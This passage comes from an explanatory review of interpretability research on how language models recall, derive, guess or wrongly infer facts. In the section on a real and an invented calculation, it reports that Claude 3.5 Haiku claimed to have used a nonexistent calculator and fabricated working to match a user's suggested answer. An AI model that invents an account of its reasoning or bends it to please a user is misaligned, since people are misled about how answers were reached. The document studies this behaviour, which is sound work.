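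If a hidden state taken three-quarters of the way through can restore the right answer, the failing run probably already lacked support for that answer at that point. The fault in these cases seems to occur before the final readout, possibly in retrieval itself. The search found only 18 to 45 such cases per model among 500 questions, so changing the format corrected few of the failures.

Studies differ on which components are responsible for these failures. Yu and colleagues traced extraction failures mainly to attention in the upper layers, while Jiang and colleagues found that MLP layers contributed more to wrong outputs. In Ruscio and Thompson's transfers, late MLP outputs rescued 50% to 90% of failing runs, while late attention outputs had a clear effect in only two of the eight models.

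The right first token doesn't guarantee the right answer either. When Ruscio and Thompson applied their edit during generation, the right token came first in 83% to 93% of failures, but the full answer was right in only about 30% to 38%. A model that begins a person's name with "John" still has to produce the surname. (These are corrected figures. An earlier version of the study normalized the final hidden state twice by mistake, and its authors have withdrawn the conclusion that different model families fail in different ways.)

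### Recognizing an answer without producing it

In another paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first token of the right answer and let it finish. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

But a first token is also a hint, since someone who learns that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. The researchers therefore compared the right first token with a wrong one of the same type and similar probability, on questions where the right token was not among the model's likely candidates. Four models continued more confidently from the right token than from the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. So the models contained some information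 about answers they didn't propose, but the signal was weak.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a stronger one in hidden states. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the right answer if the model had not produced it, and scored every answer in several ways. For each method of scoring, they calculated

K = right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all right–wrong pairs

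In one case, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Two right answers and four wrong ones were compared, making eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, was 0.375. A probe that read the hidden states ranked all eight correctly, for a K of 1.

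Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's average K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best score based on the model's output. The advantage was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This avoids a problem with many truth probes, which may detect only whether a model has stored much about the subject. All the answers to one question share a subject, so familiarity with it can't determine how the probe ranks them. The probe could still be ranking answers by how strongly the model associates them with the subject, and that association can be strong even when the answer is wrong, as with Obama and Chicago.

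Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied larger models through their outputs alone in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that led up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, including two that gave the answer and asked for the subject. By their measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. The models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first.

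Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but it counted as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly. Models may also have inferred some answers from the passages, which were typically about 100 words long, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Even so, two patterns suggest that stored facts can be hard to retrieve. The gap was much wider for rare facts than for popular ones, and models often recognized the answers to reversed questions in multiple-choice tests but couldn't produce them.

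### Facts that a model can give separately but fails to use together

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models use facts they can recall on request. Each of their 2,925 Scientist QA questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The researchers gave the models the description and the two names, and separately asked them about the decisive fact for each candidate.

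Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time. It answered both separate questions correctly in 60.66% of those errors, compared with 76% of all items. Its error rate was 19% when it answered both correctly and 40% when it didn't. The 19% is a better measure than the 60.66% of how often it failed to use what it had stored. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, this rate ranged from 2% to 34%.

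When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, errors disappeared in six of the eight settings and were no higher than 3.4% in the others. The models evidently had little trouble comparing facts they were given. They may have failed to retrieve the decisive fact while working on a different question, even though they could retrieve it when asked directly. If so, these errors are partly failures of retrieval too. The experiment measured only outputs, so it can't show whether this happened.

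Such errors are hard to detect. Detectors that read hidden states scored AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same questions, and detectors based on the output scored 0.53 to 0.58. A checker with access to both scientists' profiles scored 0.99.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, sorted sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B into 270 named groups, such as "Entity Recall". They compared true and false answers to NQ-Open, a set of direct factual questions, and concluded that retrieval stayed active during false answers but its parts were poorly coordinated.

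Their data only partly support this. Several retrieval groups, including "Entity Recall", were less active during false answers, so retrieval seems to have been weaker as well as less coordinated. The researchers describe one connection as weakened, but its negative sign means, by their own convention, that it was stronger in false answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, groups associated with looking up facts were instead more active during false answers, and groups associated with checking were less active.

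### Whether a repair could leave retrieval alone

To show that selection can be repaired separately, an intervention would have to work without access to the right answer. It should help mainly when an independent test shows that the model has stored the fact, and it should leave correct answers unchanged, including those the model derives for new questions. None of the interventions in these studies has met all three conditions.

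Yu and colleagues trained models to strengthen the right answer in MLP outputs and to favor it over the wrong answer in attention outputs. This corrected 44% to 50% of errors on reworded questions, and the models kept 89% to 96% of their earlier correct answers. But the training supplied the right answers to the original questions, so the models may have learned those facts. Yu and colleagues also didn't test questions whose answers the models would have to derive.

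Choosing among sampled answers is safer for retrieval because it leaves the model unchanged. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had used a probe to pick the best of 30 answers. When Gekhman and colleagues did the same with 1,000, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added right answers that the model had never sampled, so a lack of good candidates explains some of the remaining errors. Poor choices explain more of them, because picking a right answer whenever the model had sampled one would have given 44.3% even without the added answers, although some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. Sok and colleagues also found choosing difficult when they had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters. Two-thirds of questions then had a right candidate, but the model usually assigned more confidence to its own wrong start,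 and accuracy rose only about as much as with a standard search method.

Sun and colleagues steered their feature groups toward the pattern seen in true answers and report higher accuracy on three question sets. This is a net gain, so steering could also have made some correct answers wrong.

Reasoning before answering has had the best results so far. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of facts that were stored but not directly known, compared with 5% to 20% of facts that were not stored. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that further training can make reasoning better at recovering facts. But reasoning gives a model more chances to retrieve a fact, so its success doesn't show that the original error was in selection. Reasoning can also produce new errors. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni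 and colleagues, 2026) found that models that invented facts while reasoning were more likely to give a false final answer, and that favoring reasoning without invented facts improved accuracy.

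## Answering without a stored fact: combining facts, using cues and guessing

A model can answer a question even if it hasn't stored the answer. It may derive the answer from facts it has stored, infer it from a cue such as the sound of a name, or guess something of the right type. Each method can produce both true and false answers. But the methods rely on partly different components, which affects what engineers could suppress without losing correct answers.

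### Combining two facts

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a simple derivation in detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model from 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin" without writing out any steps. It might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

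The researchers built a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the MLP layers. Most of these features are easier to interpret than neurons. They used the model to draw an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features were active on this prompt and how strongly each one raised or lowered the others. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a separate group that promotes the names of capital cities. That group and the Texas features together raised the score of "Austin".

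The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions by changing feature activity in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the group of features that promotes capitals made Claude complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The most informative test replaced the intermediate result, Texas, with California. The researchers ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. So the second step seems to find the capital of whichever state the first step supplies, presumably even if that state is wrong. A model that had stored Dallas as a city in Oklahoma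 could answer "Oklahoma City" in the same way.

The graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model was therefore using a simple association between the two cities as well as its derivation, and on this prompt both favored the right answer.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from their successes, and say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But Arora and colleagues found much the same process in another model, Llama 3.1 8B. When they traced the Dallas question, they found neurons that fell into the same groups as Claude's features. They then tested 50 questions about state capitals. On most of them, changing the activity of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", so the false answer was the correct result of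 the first step. In a follow-up paper, *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the grouping and labeling of neurons and again found an interpretable circuit for these questions.

Models can also infer a middle step that the prompt never mentions. For example, a prompt might pair the Eiffel Tower with the euro and Mount Fuji with the yen, then leave the model to complete the pair for Big Ben. The model has to work out that a country links each landmark to its currency. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found that Gemma 2 27B solved such two-step puzzles with high accuracy when given 20 examples, apparently by inferring the unstated link first.

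### Chains of more than two facts

Models often fail to combine facts that they can recall separately. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions that require two to four facts, and on each fact individually. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often the models got the combined question wrong when they had answered every individual question correctly.

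| Facts to combine | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 56% | 41% |
| Three | 73% | 59% |
| Four | 81% | 59% |

Liu and colleagues copied hidden states into another prompt that led the model to describe what those states encoded. If a model works through a chain in order, the first intermediate result should become readable at an earlier layer than the final answer. This happened for two-fact questions, but not for four-fact questions in Llama. There, the answer first became readable at the last token around layer 4 on average, while the first intermediate result became readable at the subject between layers 5 and 6.

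The researchers suggest that a question's wording can activate a likely answer, through what they call an intuition-like signal, before the model has worked through the steps. Disturbing early-layer activity at the last few tokens harmed GPT-J's correct answers more than disturbing it at the subject did, while the reverse was true for Llama. GPT-J, the weaker model, may therefore have relied more on this signal. Such an early answer could be little more than a common reply to similarly worded questions, in which case some correct answers to multi-step questions are partly lucky guesses.

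When the models failed despite knowing every fact, the later facts in the chain were harder to read from the early layers, and the right answer often didn't stand out in the late layers. So the model often seems to retrieve a fact too weakly when it is part of a longer question. This may also explain the errors on Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists.

### A real calculation and an invented one

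Lindsey and colleagues also traced arithmetic that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out step by step. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the attribution graph showed it finding the square root of 64 and using that to reach the answer. The model can't directly calculate the cosine of 23423, and when a problem required it, the model wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

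The model was apparently guessing, although the researchers note that their method could have missed some computation. The model might also have used general knowledge to guess, since the cosine of a random large number is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0.

In a third version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5. The graph showed it working backward, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written calculation to reach the new one. On the square-root problem, however, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

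The cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so the model's answer was right to one decimal place even though it came entirely from the user's suggestion. Checking the number alone would not have shown that the model had invented its calculation.

### Recall, cues and guesses

Many answers come from cues or guesses rather than from recall or a chain of steps. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) built four sets of prompts to separate such cases and tested GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on them.

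For exact recall, the researchers used real facts that a model has probably stored because their subjects have many Wikipedia page views. They kept cases where the right answer was among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings of the question and no obvious cue pointed to it.

The examples of heuristic recall use invented names, so a model can't have stored any facts about them. They include only predictions that were stable across wordings and that a single known cue could explain. The cue can be the apparent nationality of a name or the wording of the prompt, as when a model gives "London" after "was born in" regardless of the subject.

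The guesswork set contains real subjects for whom the model gave an answer of the right type, such as a city, but not consistently across wordings. The last set, generic language modeling, contains openings of Wikipedia sentences that don't continue with a name or a number.

Saynova and colleagues then added noise to the subject and restored the original activity one part at a time. For exact recall, the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token mattered most, as in the standard account of recall. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the prompt's last token mattered most. No single position stood out for heuristic recall in this test. But when they read the outputs of individual layers, the answer seemed to come from MLP layers at the prompt's last token, after little or no retrieval at the subject.

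Blocking attention from the last token to the subject gave similar results. It reduced the probability of the model's answer by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text, and had little effect on heuristic recall. The small effect on heuristic recall is odd for answers based on names, since a model needs information from a Swedish-sounding name to use it as a cue. The heuristic set mixes these answers with ones that depend only on the prompt's wording, so the average may hide a difference between the two.

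These results also qualify the earlier research on recall. Saynova and colleagues found that, of the 1,209 facts behind Geva and colleagues' prompts, GPT-2 XL could have completed 510 from a cue, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorized them. A mixed set in which only a third of the answers were exact recall still produced the standard pattern. The evidence for middle-layer MLPs still holds, since it was clearest in the exact-recall set. But a correct answer doesn't show that the model recalled the fact.

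A model that relies on a cue can produce true and false answers in the same way. If it had stored nothing about Astrid Lindgren or Scarlett Johansson and relied only on their surnames, it might say that both were born in Sweden. It would be right about Lindgren and wrong about Johansson, who was born in New York, but nothing in its processing would distinguish the true answer from the false one. This is an inference from Saynova and colleagues' results, which don't show it directly because the people in their study were invented and have no true birthplaces. Wang, Dong and colleagues' experiment with surnames supports it more directly.

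Cue-based answers seem to make little use of the MLP layers that retrieve facts about a subject, so suppressing these answers might leave exact recall largely intact, though it would also remove the correct ones. Switching off late MLP layers would be a poor way to suppress them, because the model also needs those layers to write ordinary text.

### Shortcuts that form during training

A model sometimes makes false steps when it has learned the right connections but uses them in the wrong place or skips some of them. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how this develops by training small transformers from scratch to find routes through networks of points. Each point stands for a person or thing, each link for a relation between two of them, and each route for a chain of reasoning.

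In the first experiment, each prompt listed some of the links in a ten-point network, and the models had to give a route that used only those links. Early in training, they often used links that were in the full network but missing from the prompt, which Dai and colleagues call path reuse.

Models trained on 20% of the available examples eventually learned to follow the prompt. With only 0.1%, the errors persisted however long training continued, even though prediction loss kept falling. Path reuse is therefore a sign of too little training on following the prompt, and the network's underlying knowledge is correct.

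The second experiment gave the models only a start and a destination, so they had to rely on links they had memorized. The networks had 1,000 points, which the researchers divided into communities with many links inside them and few between them. A route counted as correct only if every link in it was real. Accuracy was nearly perfect at first, then fell as training continued on the same data, from 1.0 to 0.98 in one network with 10 communities and from 0.97 to 0.85 in one with 50.

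The models had begun to skip points, moving directly between points that had no direct link. Dai and colleagues call this path compression. The most common error was a jump to a point three links away, and these jumps became more frequent during training. The models tended to skip points with few outgoing links, including those that connected communities, and to jump to points with many.

The researchers suggest that the model associates points that often occur in the same routes, even if no link joins them. When that association is stronger than a rarer link to the true next point, the model skips ahead. The false completion about Obama and Chicago could arise in a similar way. Path compression occurred in three different transformer designs, and adding layers did not prevent it.

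It also happened in ordinary language. Dai and colleagues invented a network of 500 people with 40 kinds of relationship, had a language model turn routes through it into short stories, and trained new models on these stories. The number of intermediate people the models included in their own stories peaked early in training and then fell, although the models' loss remained low.

The direct connection from Dallas to Austin in Claude looks like a longer chain compressed into one step, although Lindsey and colleagues did not study how it formed. Such a shortcut helps when a question asks only for the end of the chain. Dai and colleagues required their models to state each link, so a similar jump became a false claim. A shortcut can therefore produce a true or a false answer depending on what the question asks for.

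Training can partly reverse compression. Reinforcement learning that rewarded real links raised accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct routes raised it by up to about 20 points, but the results were unstable in the models with the most compression. Both methods relied on outside knowledge of which links were real.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large commercial models. Dai and colleagues trained their models on the same small data set many times, while large models are trained on much of their text only a few times. But well-known facts recur in many documents, so compression seems more likely for them than for obscure facts.

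### What marks a sound derivation

In the traced examples, a sound derivation contains an intermediate result that comes from the question and determines the answer. For example, the model derives Texas from Dallas, and replacing Texas with California changes the answer to match. No intermediate result was visible when the model guessed a cosine. When its answer matched the user's, there was an intermediate result, but it came from the user's answer rather than the question.

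This distinguishes a derived answer from an invented one, but a derived answer can still be false, because a chain of reasoning would have the same structure if the model had stored one of its facts incorrectly. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether any internal sign of genuine reasoning is reliable across enough prompts to serve as an automatic test.

Some internal patterns hold across many prompts. Saynova and colleagues trained a small classifier on the results of their noise experiments, and it assigned prompts to the correct one of the four sets 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The classifier could have learned incidental differences, such as invented names that appear in only one set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found systematic differences in internal activity between tests that mainly require recall and tests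 that mainly require reasoning, but made no causal claims. Neither result distinguishes sound derivations from unsound ones.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested this more directly, for steps that a model writes out. They drew an attribution graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote while solving logic, arithmetic and school math problems. A classifier then used properties of the graph, such as the number of active features and how strongly they influenced the output, to predict whether the step was correct. These are its AUROC scores, with those of the best of ten other methods:

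| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| School math problems | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Correct and incorrect steps therefore differ internally, at least in these tasks. But to catch 95% of the incorrect steps, the classifier would have to wrongly flag 37% of the correct ones in arithmetic and 80% in the school problems. In a simplified map of the graphs, the incorrect steps lay within the wider range of the correct ones, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that many errors are near misses.

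The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic, it scored only 0.57 on the school problems, and after training on the school problems it did worse than chance on logic. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance. The classifier seems to learn what errors look like in each task it was trained on, which would limit its use on new kinds of question.

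Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct individual errors. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly found that 5 + 9 is 14, but then multiplied by 7 one step too early, before adding the other 7. The graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers suppressed that feature at that point, the model added first, reached 21, and then multiplied by 7 to get the correct answer, 147.

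## How training on new facts teaches both true and false inferences

An inference is hard to trace to its source when nobody knows everything in a model's training data. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, avoids this problem because researchers can invent people, choose which facts about them to include, and then ask the model about the facts they left out. Models often answer from patterns in the examples, even when those patterns are arbitrary.

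### Out-of-context reasoning

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a consequence from facts that a model learned in training and that are not in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues introduced the term in 2023. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes one of their examples, in which they fine-tuned a model on descriptions of an invented chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. The effects can spread far beyond the training examples. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved in general as if it were from the nineteenth century.

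Fine-tuning a language model on new facts can lead to correct inferences, but it can also cause errors. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a model that learned "John Doe lives in Tokyo" could say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. The paper proposes that some components store the new fact as a change in their weights, and that others, which formed during the original training, retrieve and use it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) found that the more new facts a model learned, the more errors it made about facts it already knew.

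Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that out-of-context reasoning explains both effects.

### Teaching models about invented people

Huang and colleagues made up 100 names and divided them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared two facts, such as being born in Brazil and programming in Assembly. The fine-tuning data gave the country for all 100 people but the programming language for only four people in each group. They then tested which language the model predicted for the other 80.

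Huang and colleagues used five pairings of facts. One was true to life and matched the city where a person lives with its language, such as Paris with French. Another shuffled the same cities and languages, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin. The other three linked countries to programming languages, professions to disliked colors, and sports to kinds of music. They call the inference generalization when the pairing is true to life and hallucination when it is arbitrary.

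To score a model, they ranked all ten answers in a pairing, for example five countries and five programming languages, by the probability the model gave them. The answer that fitted the pairing got rank 0 if it was the most probable, rank 1 if it came second, and so on. The mean rank is the average over the test people. A model that had learned only that the answer must be a programming language, and guessed among the five, would have a mean rank of about 2.0.

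| Model | City and language | Same, shuffled | Country and programming language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models learned the true link almost perfectly, with mean ranks of 0.00 to 0.13, where 0 means the expected answer came first. For the arbitrary links, mean ranks ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. The lowest was OLMo's result for programming languages. Each person for whom the expected answer did not come first adds at least 1 to the total of the ranks, so OLMo must have put the arbitrarily linked language first for at least 85% of the test people, after seeing only four examples per country.

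But the results vary a lot. Of the 20 scores for arbitrary links, 17 are better than guessing among the five answers of the right type, though some only slightly. Qwen's 4.55 and 3.63 are worse than guessing, and Mistral's 2.10 is slightly worse. Huang and colleagues also tried six learning rates for each combination of model and pairing, then reported the result with the lowest rank on the test people, which makes all the scores look somewhat better than they would on a fresh test.

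They ran a further test on 500 real people from PopQA, a set of factual questions, with ten birthplaces that they paired at random with ten sports. This time the training data gave the sport for half of the people. The mean ranks ran from 0.68 for Gemma to 3.30 for Qwen, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the ten sports. (The standard error of 4.26 that they report for Llama, on a mean rank of 2.29, is larger than three runs could produce and must be a mistake.)

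The true pairing had an advantage, because a model that already associates Paris with French can infer without any examples that a new Parisian speaks French. It had to learn the arbitrary pairings from the fine-tuning data. The experiment shows that one kind of training can produce both true and arbitrary inferences, but Huang and colleagues did not examine the five models' internal activity, so it doesn't show whether the same components produce both.

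### A transformer small enough to analyze

To explain how a model could learn a link from so few examples, Huang and colleagues analyzed a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Its input is a name, a relation and an end marker, and its output is an answer. Each word is a separate symbol with no built-in similarity to any other.

An attention head transforms what it copies in two steps. A value matrix turns each token's vector into another vector, often a shorter one, and an output matrix turns that into the head's contribution to the residual stream. (This output matrix belongs to the head. A full-sized model has another one that produces the final logits.) In the small model, the head's contribution gives the logits directly. Multiplying the value and output matrices together gives a single merged matrix, with one entry for each combination of answer and input token.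 If the head gives the name and the relation equal attention, then

logit of an answer = entry for that answer and the name + entry for that answer and the relation

Researchers who study transformers mathematically often train the merged matrix directly because it is simpler. The merged and separate versions can represent exactly the same functions if the vectors between the two matrices are long enough, but Huang and colleagues found that the two versions learn differently. They simulated 80 people in 20 groups of four and included the second fact for only one person per group in the training data. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices predicted the second fact for the other 60 people. In the merged version, the matrix entries that would have linked those people to their second facts stayed at zero.

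Many different sets of weights fit the training data, and gradient descent, the usual training method, is more likely to reach some than others. In this setting, it tends toward the smallest weights that score every correct training answer above the other answers by at least a fixed margin. How size is measured depends on which matrices the training adjusts.

The relevant size for the merged matrix is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For separate matrices, it is the nuclear norm of their product, the sum of the product's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. If every column repeats the same pattern, only one singular value is above zero, so repetition tends to keep the nuclear norm low.

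### An example with one missing fact

Suppose Alice and Raul both live in Paris. The training data say that Alice speaks French but don't mention Raul's language. A simplified version of the merged matrix would be

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

where x is how strongly Raul's name raises the logit of "French". For a matrix with two rows and two columns, the square of the nuclear norm equals the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. The determinant here is x − 1, so

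nuclear norm = √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

Frobenius norm = √(3 + x²)

These are the norms for several values of x:

| x | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.65 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, where Raul's column is identical to Alice's, so training that minimizes it fills in the missing fact. The Frobenius norm is smallest at x = 0, so training that minimizes it leaves the fact out. The calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean. If "French" were "Java", the numbers would be the same, and a model trained to minimize the nuclear norm would infer that Raul programs in Java.

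With more people whose language is missing, the inference becomes weaker. Suppose three people are in Raul's position, so that the second row is 1, x, x, x. The square of the nuclear norm is then 5 + 3x² + 2√3|1 − x|, which is smallest at x = 1/√3, or about 0.58. Huang and colleagues' general result gives the same number. For people whose second fact was not in the training data, they prove that the right answer's logit exceeds any other by at least

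min(√(m_train ÷ m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people in each group whose second fact was in the training data, and m_test is the number whose second fact was not. The units are such that the margin on the training data is at least 1. One training person and three test people give √(1/3), or 0.58, and the 4 and 16 people in the language-model experiment would give 0.5. For the merged matrix, the margin over other answers of the same type is exactly zero.

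Even a small margin can lead to a confident answer, because the weights keep growing as training continues while their proportions settle. When the training answers lead by 10 logits, an answer with a relative margin of 0.58 leads by about 5.8 logits, making it more than 300 times as probable as any single rival. This is true for arbitrary links as well as real ones.

### How far the one-layer result reaches

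The proofs are less complete for separate matrices than for the merged one. Huang and colleagues prove that training with separate matrices tends toward a solution that meets the standard conditions for being the smallest, but not that it is the smallest, which the bound requires. Others have proved this for problems with two possible answers, and Huang and colleagues conjecture that it holds for more. The bound also assumes fixed attention weights. Huang and colleagues prove that the merged version still fails when these weights can change during training, given a symmetrical starting point, but they leave the separate version for future work.

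Real transformers have separate value and output matrices, so the version that makes inferences is the more realistic one. But they also have many layers, MLPs, and word representations shaped by earlier training. In the small model, every consistent pairing is equally easy to learn, but all five language models in the table learned the true pairing better than any arbitrary one. The theory therefore plausibly explains why a few examples can be enough to create a link, but it doesn't predict which links a large model will learn most easily.

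*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a different account of hallucination, based on a different one-layer model that has an MLP to store facts. This model makes errors when the fine-tuning examples cover too few of the ways the original training text expressed those facts. The facts are still stored, but the model can't retrieve them in response to the new kind of prompt, whereas Huang and colleagues' model makes errors by inferring too much.

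### Links that exist before fine-tuning

Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, studied the links that models already have before they learn anything new. They gave Llama 3 models prompts such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", with 10,000 different words in place of X. They recorded the logits for a set of cities and countries and fitted the equation

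country logits = W × city logits + b

where W is a matrix with one weight for each combination of city and country, and b is a constant for each country. They fitted the equation on half of the words and tested it on the other half, where the predicted and actual logits had a correlation of 0.89.

Many of the weights matched real geography. Shanghai, for example, had its highest weight for China. But only 42% of cities had their highest weight for the right country. In one comparison, Indianapolis had a weight of 0.15 for India and −0.05 for the United States. Peng and colleagues attribute such errors to superficial similarities between names.

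These weights helped predict what a model would infer after fine-tuning. When researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that someone lived in Shanghai, it inferred that the person lived in China, but it placed someone from Indianapolis in India. Overall, the model inferred the right country 54% of the time, compared with less than 1% by chance.

The model could answer wrongly even when the highest weight was on the correct answer. Helsinki had its highest weight for Finland, but the model answered "Sweden" because it started with a much higher probability for Sweden. For arithmetic prompts, the equation fitted well but mostly linked each number to itself. After learning an answer to "X+1=", the model tended to give the same number for "X+2=", and it never answered "X+2=" correctly.

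Peng and colleagues then replaced all of the model's middle layers with one small network but kept its original word representations. After training on paired sentences about cities and countries, this network inferred the right country for new cases 98% of the time. When they shuffled the countries, so that Shanghai went with Japan and Paris with China, the success rate fell to 23%. Word representations therefore make some links much easier to learn than others, an effect that the symbols in Huang and colleagues' small model can't have.

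In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) find that the facts a model already has can also shape what it infers about arbitrary new ones. They took 70 relations, such as the continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then taught models the labels for some places, including Paris, without mentioning continents, and tested whether the models gave Munich the same label as Paris.

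In 11 models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, success correlated strongly with how well a linear probe could read the original relation from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. Within each model, this correlation across relations was 0.87 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the model's ability to recall the original facts. A model can therefore state a fact reliably and still make little use of it when learning something new.

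The probe also helped predict the models' errors. Labeling Munich "zebra", for example, amounted to placing it in Asia. The wrong answer was among the probe's three highest-ranked answers in 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects. Most errors remain unexplained, but correct and incorrect inferences seem to rely partly on the same structure in the hidden states.

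### Whether the falsehood lies in the data

One could object that Huang and colleagues' models generalized correctly instead of hallucinating, and that any falsehood lies in the data. Everyone in the data who was born in Brazil and had a known programming language used Assembly, and the other four countries were just as consistent. If each of the 20 people had used one of the five languages at random, the chance that all four people from each country used the same language would be about one in 30 billion, so it is reasonable to infer a rule. The people are also invented, so no fact about them contradicts the inference.

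The objection is largely right for this experiment. The test on real people doesn't refute it, because Huang and colleagues assigned the birthplaces and sports at random, so most of the training statements were false. Mehri and Schütze's labels were just as arbitrary, but their training text presented them as emblems in a novel, so giving Munich a crab is correct within that fiction.

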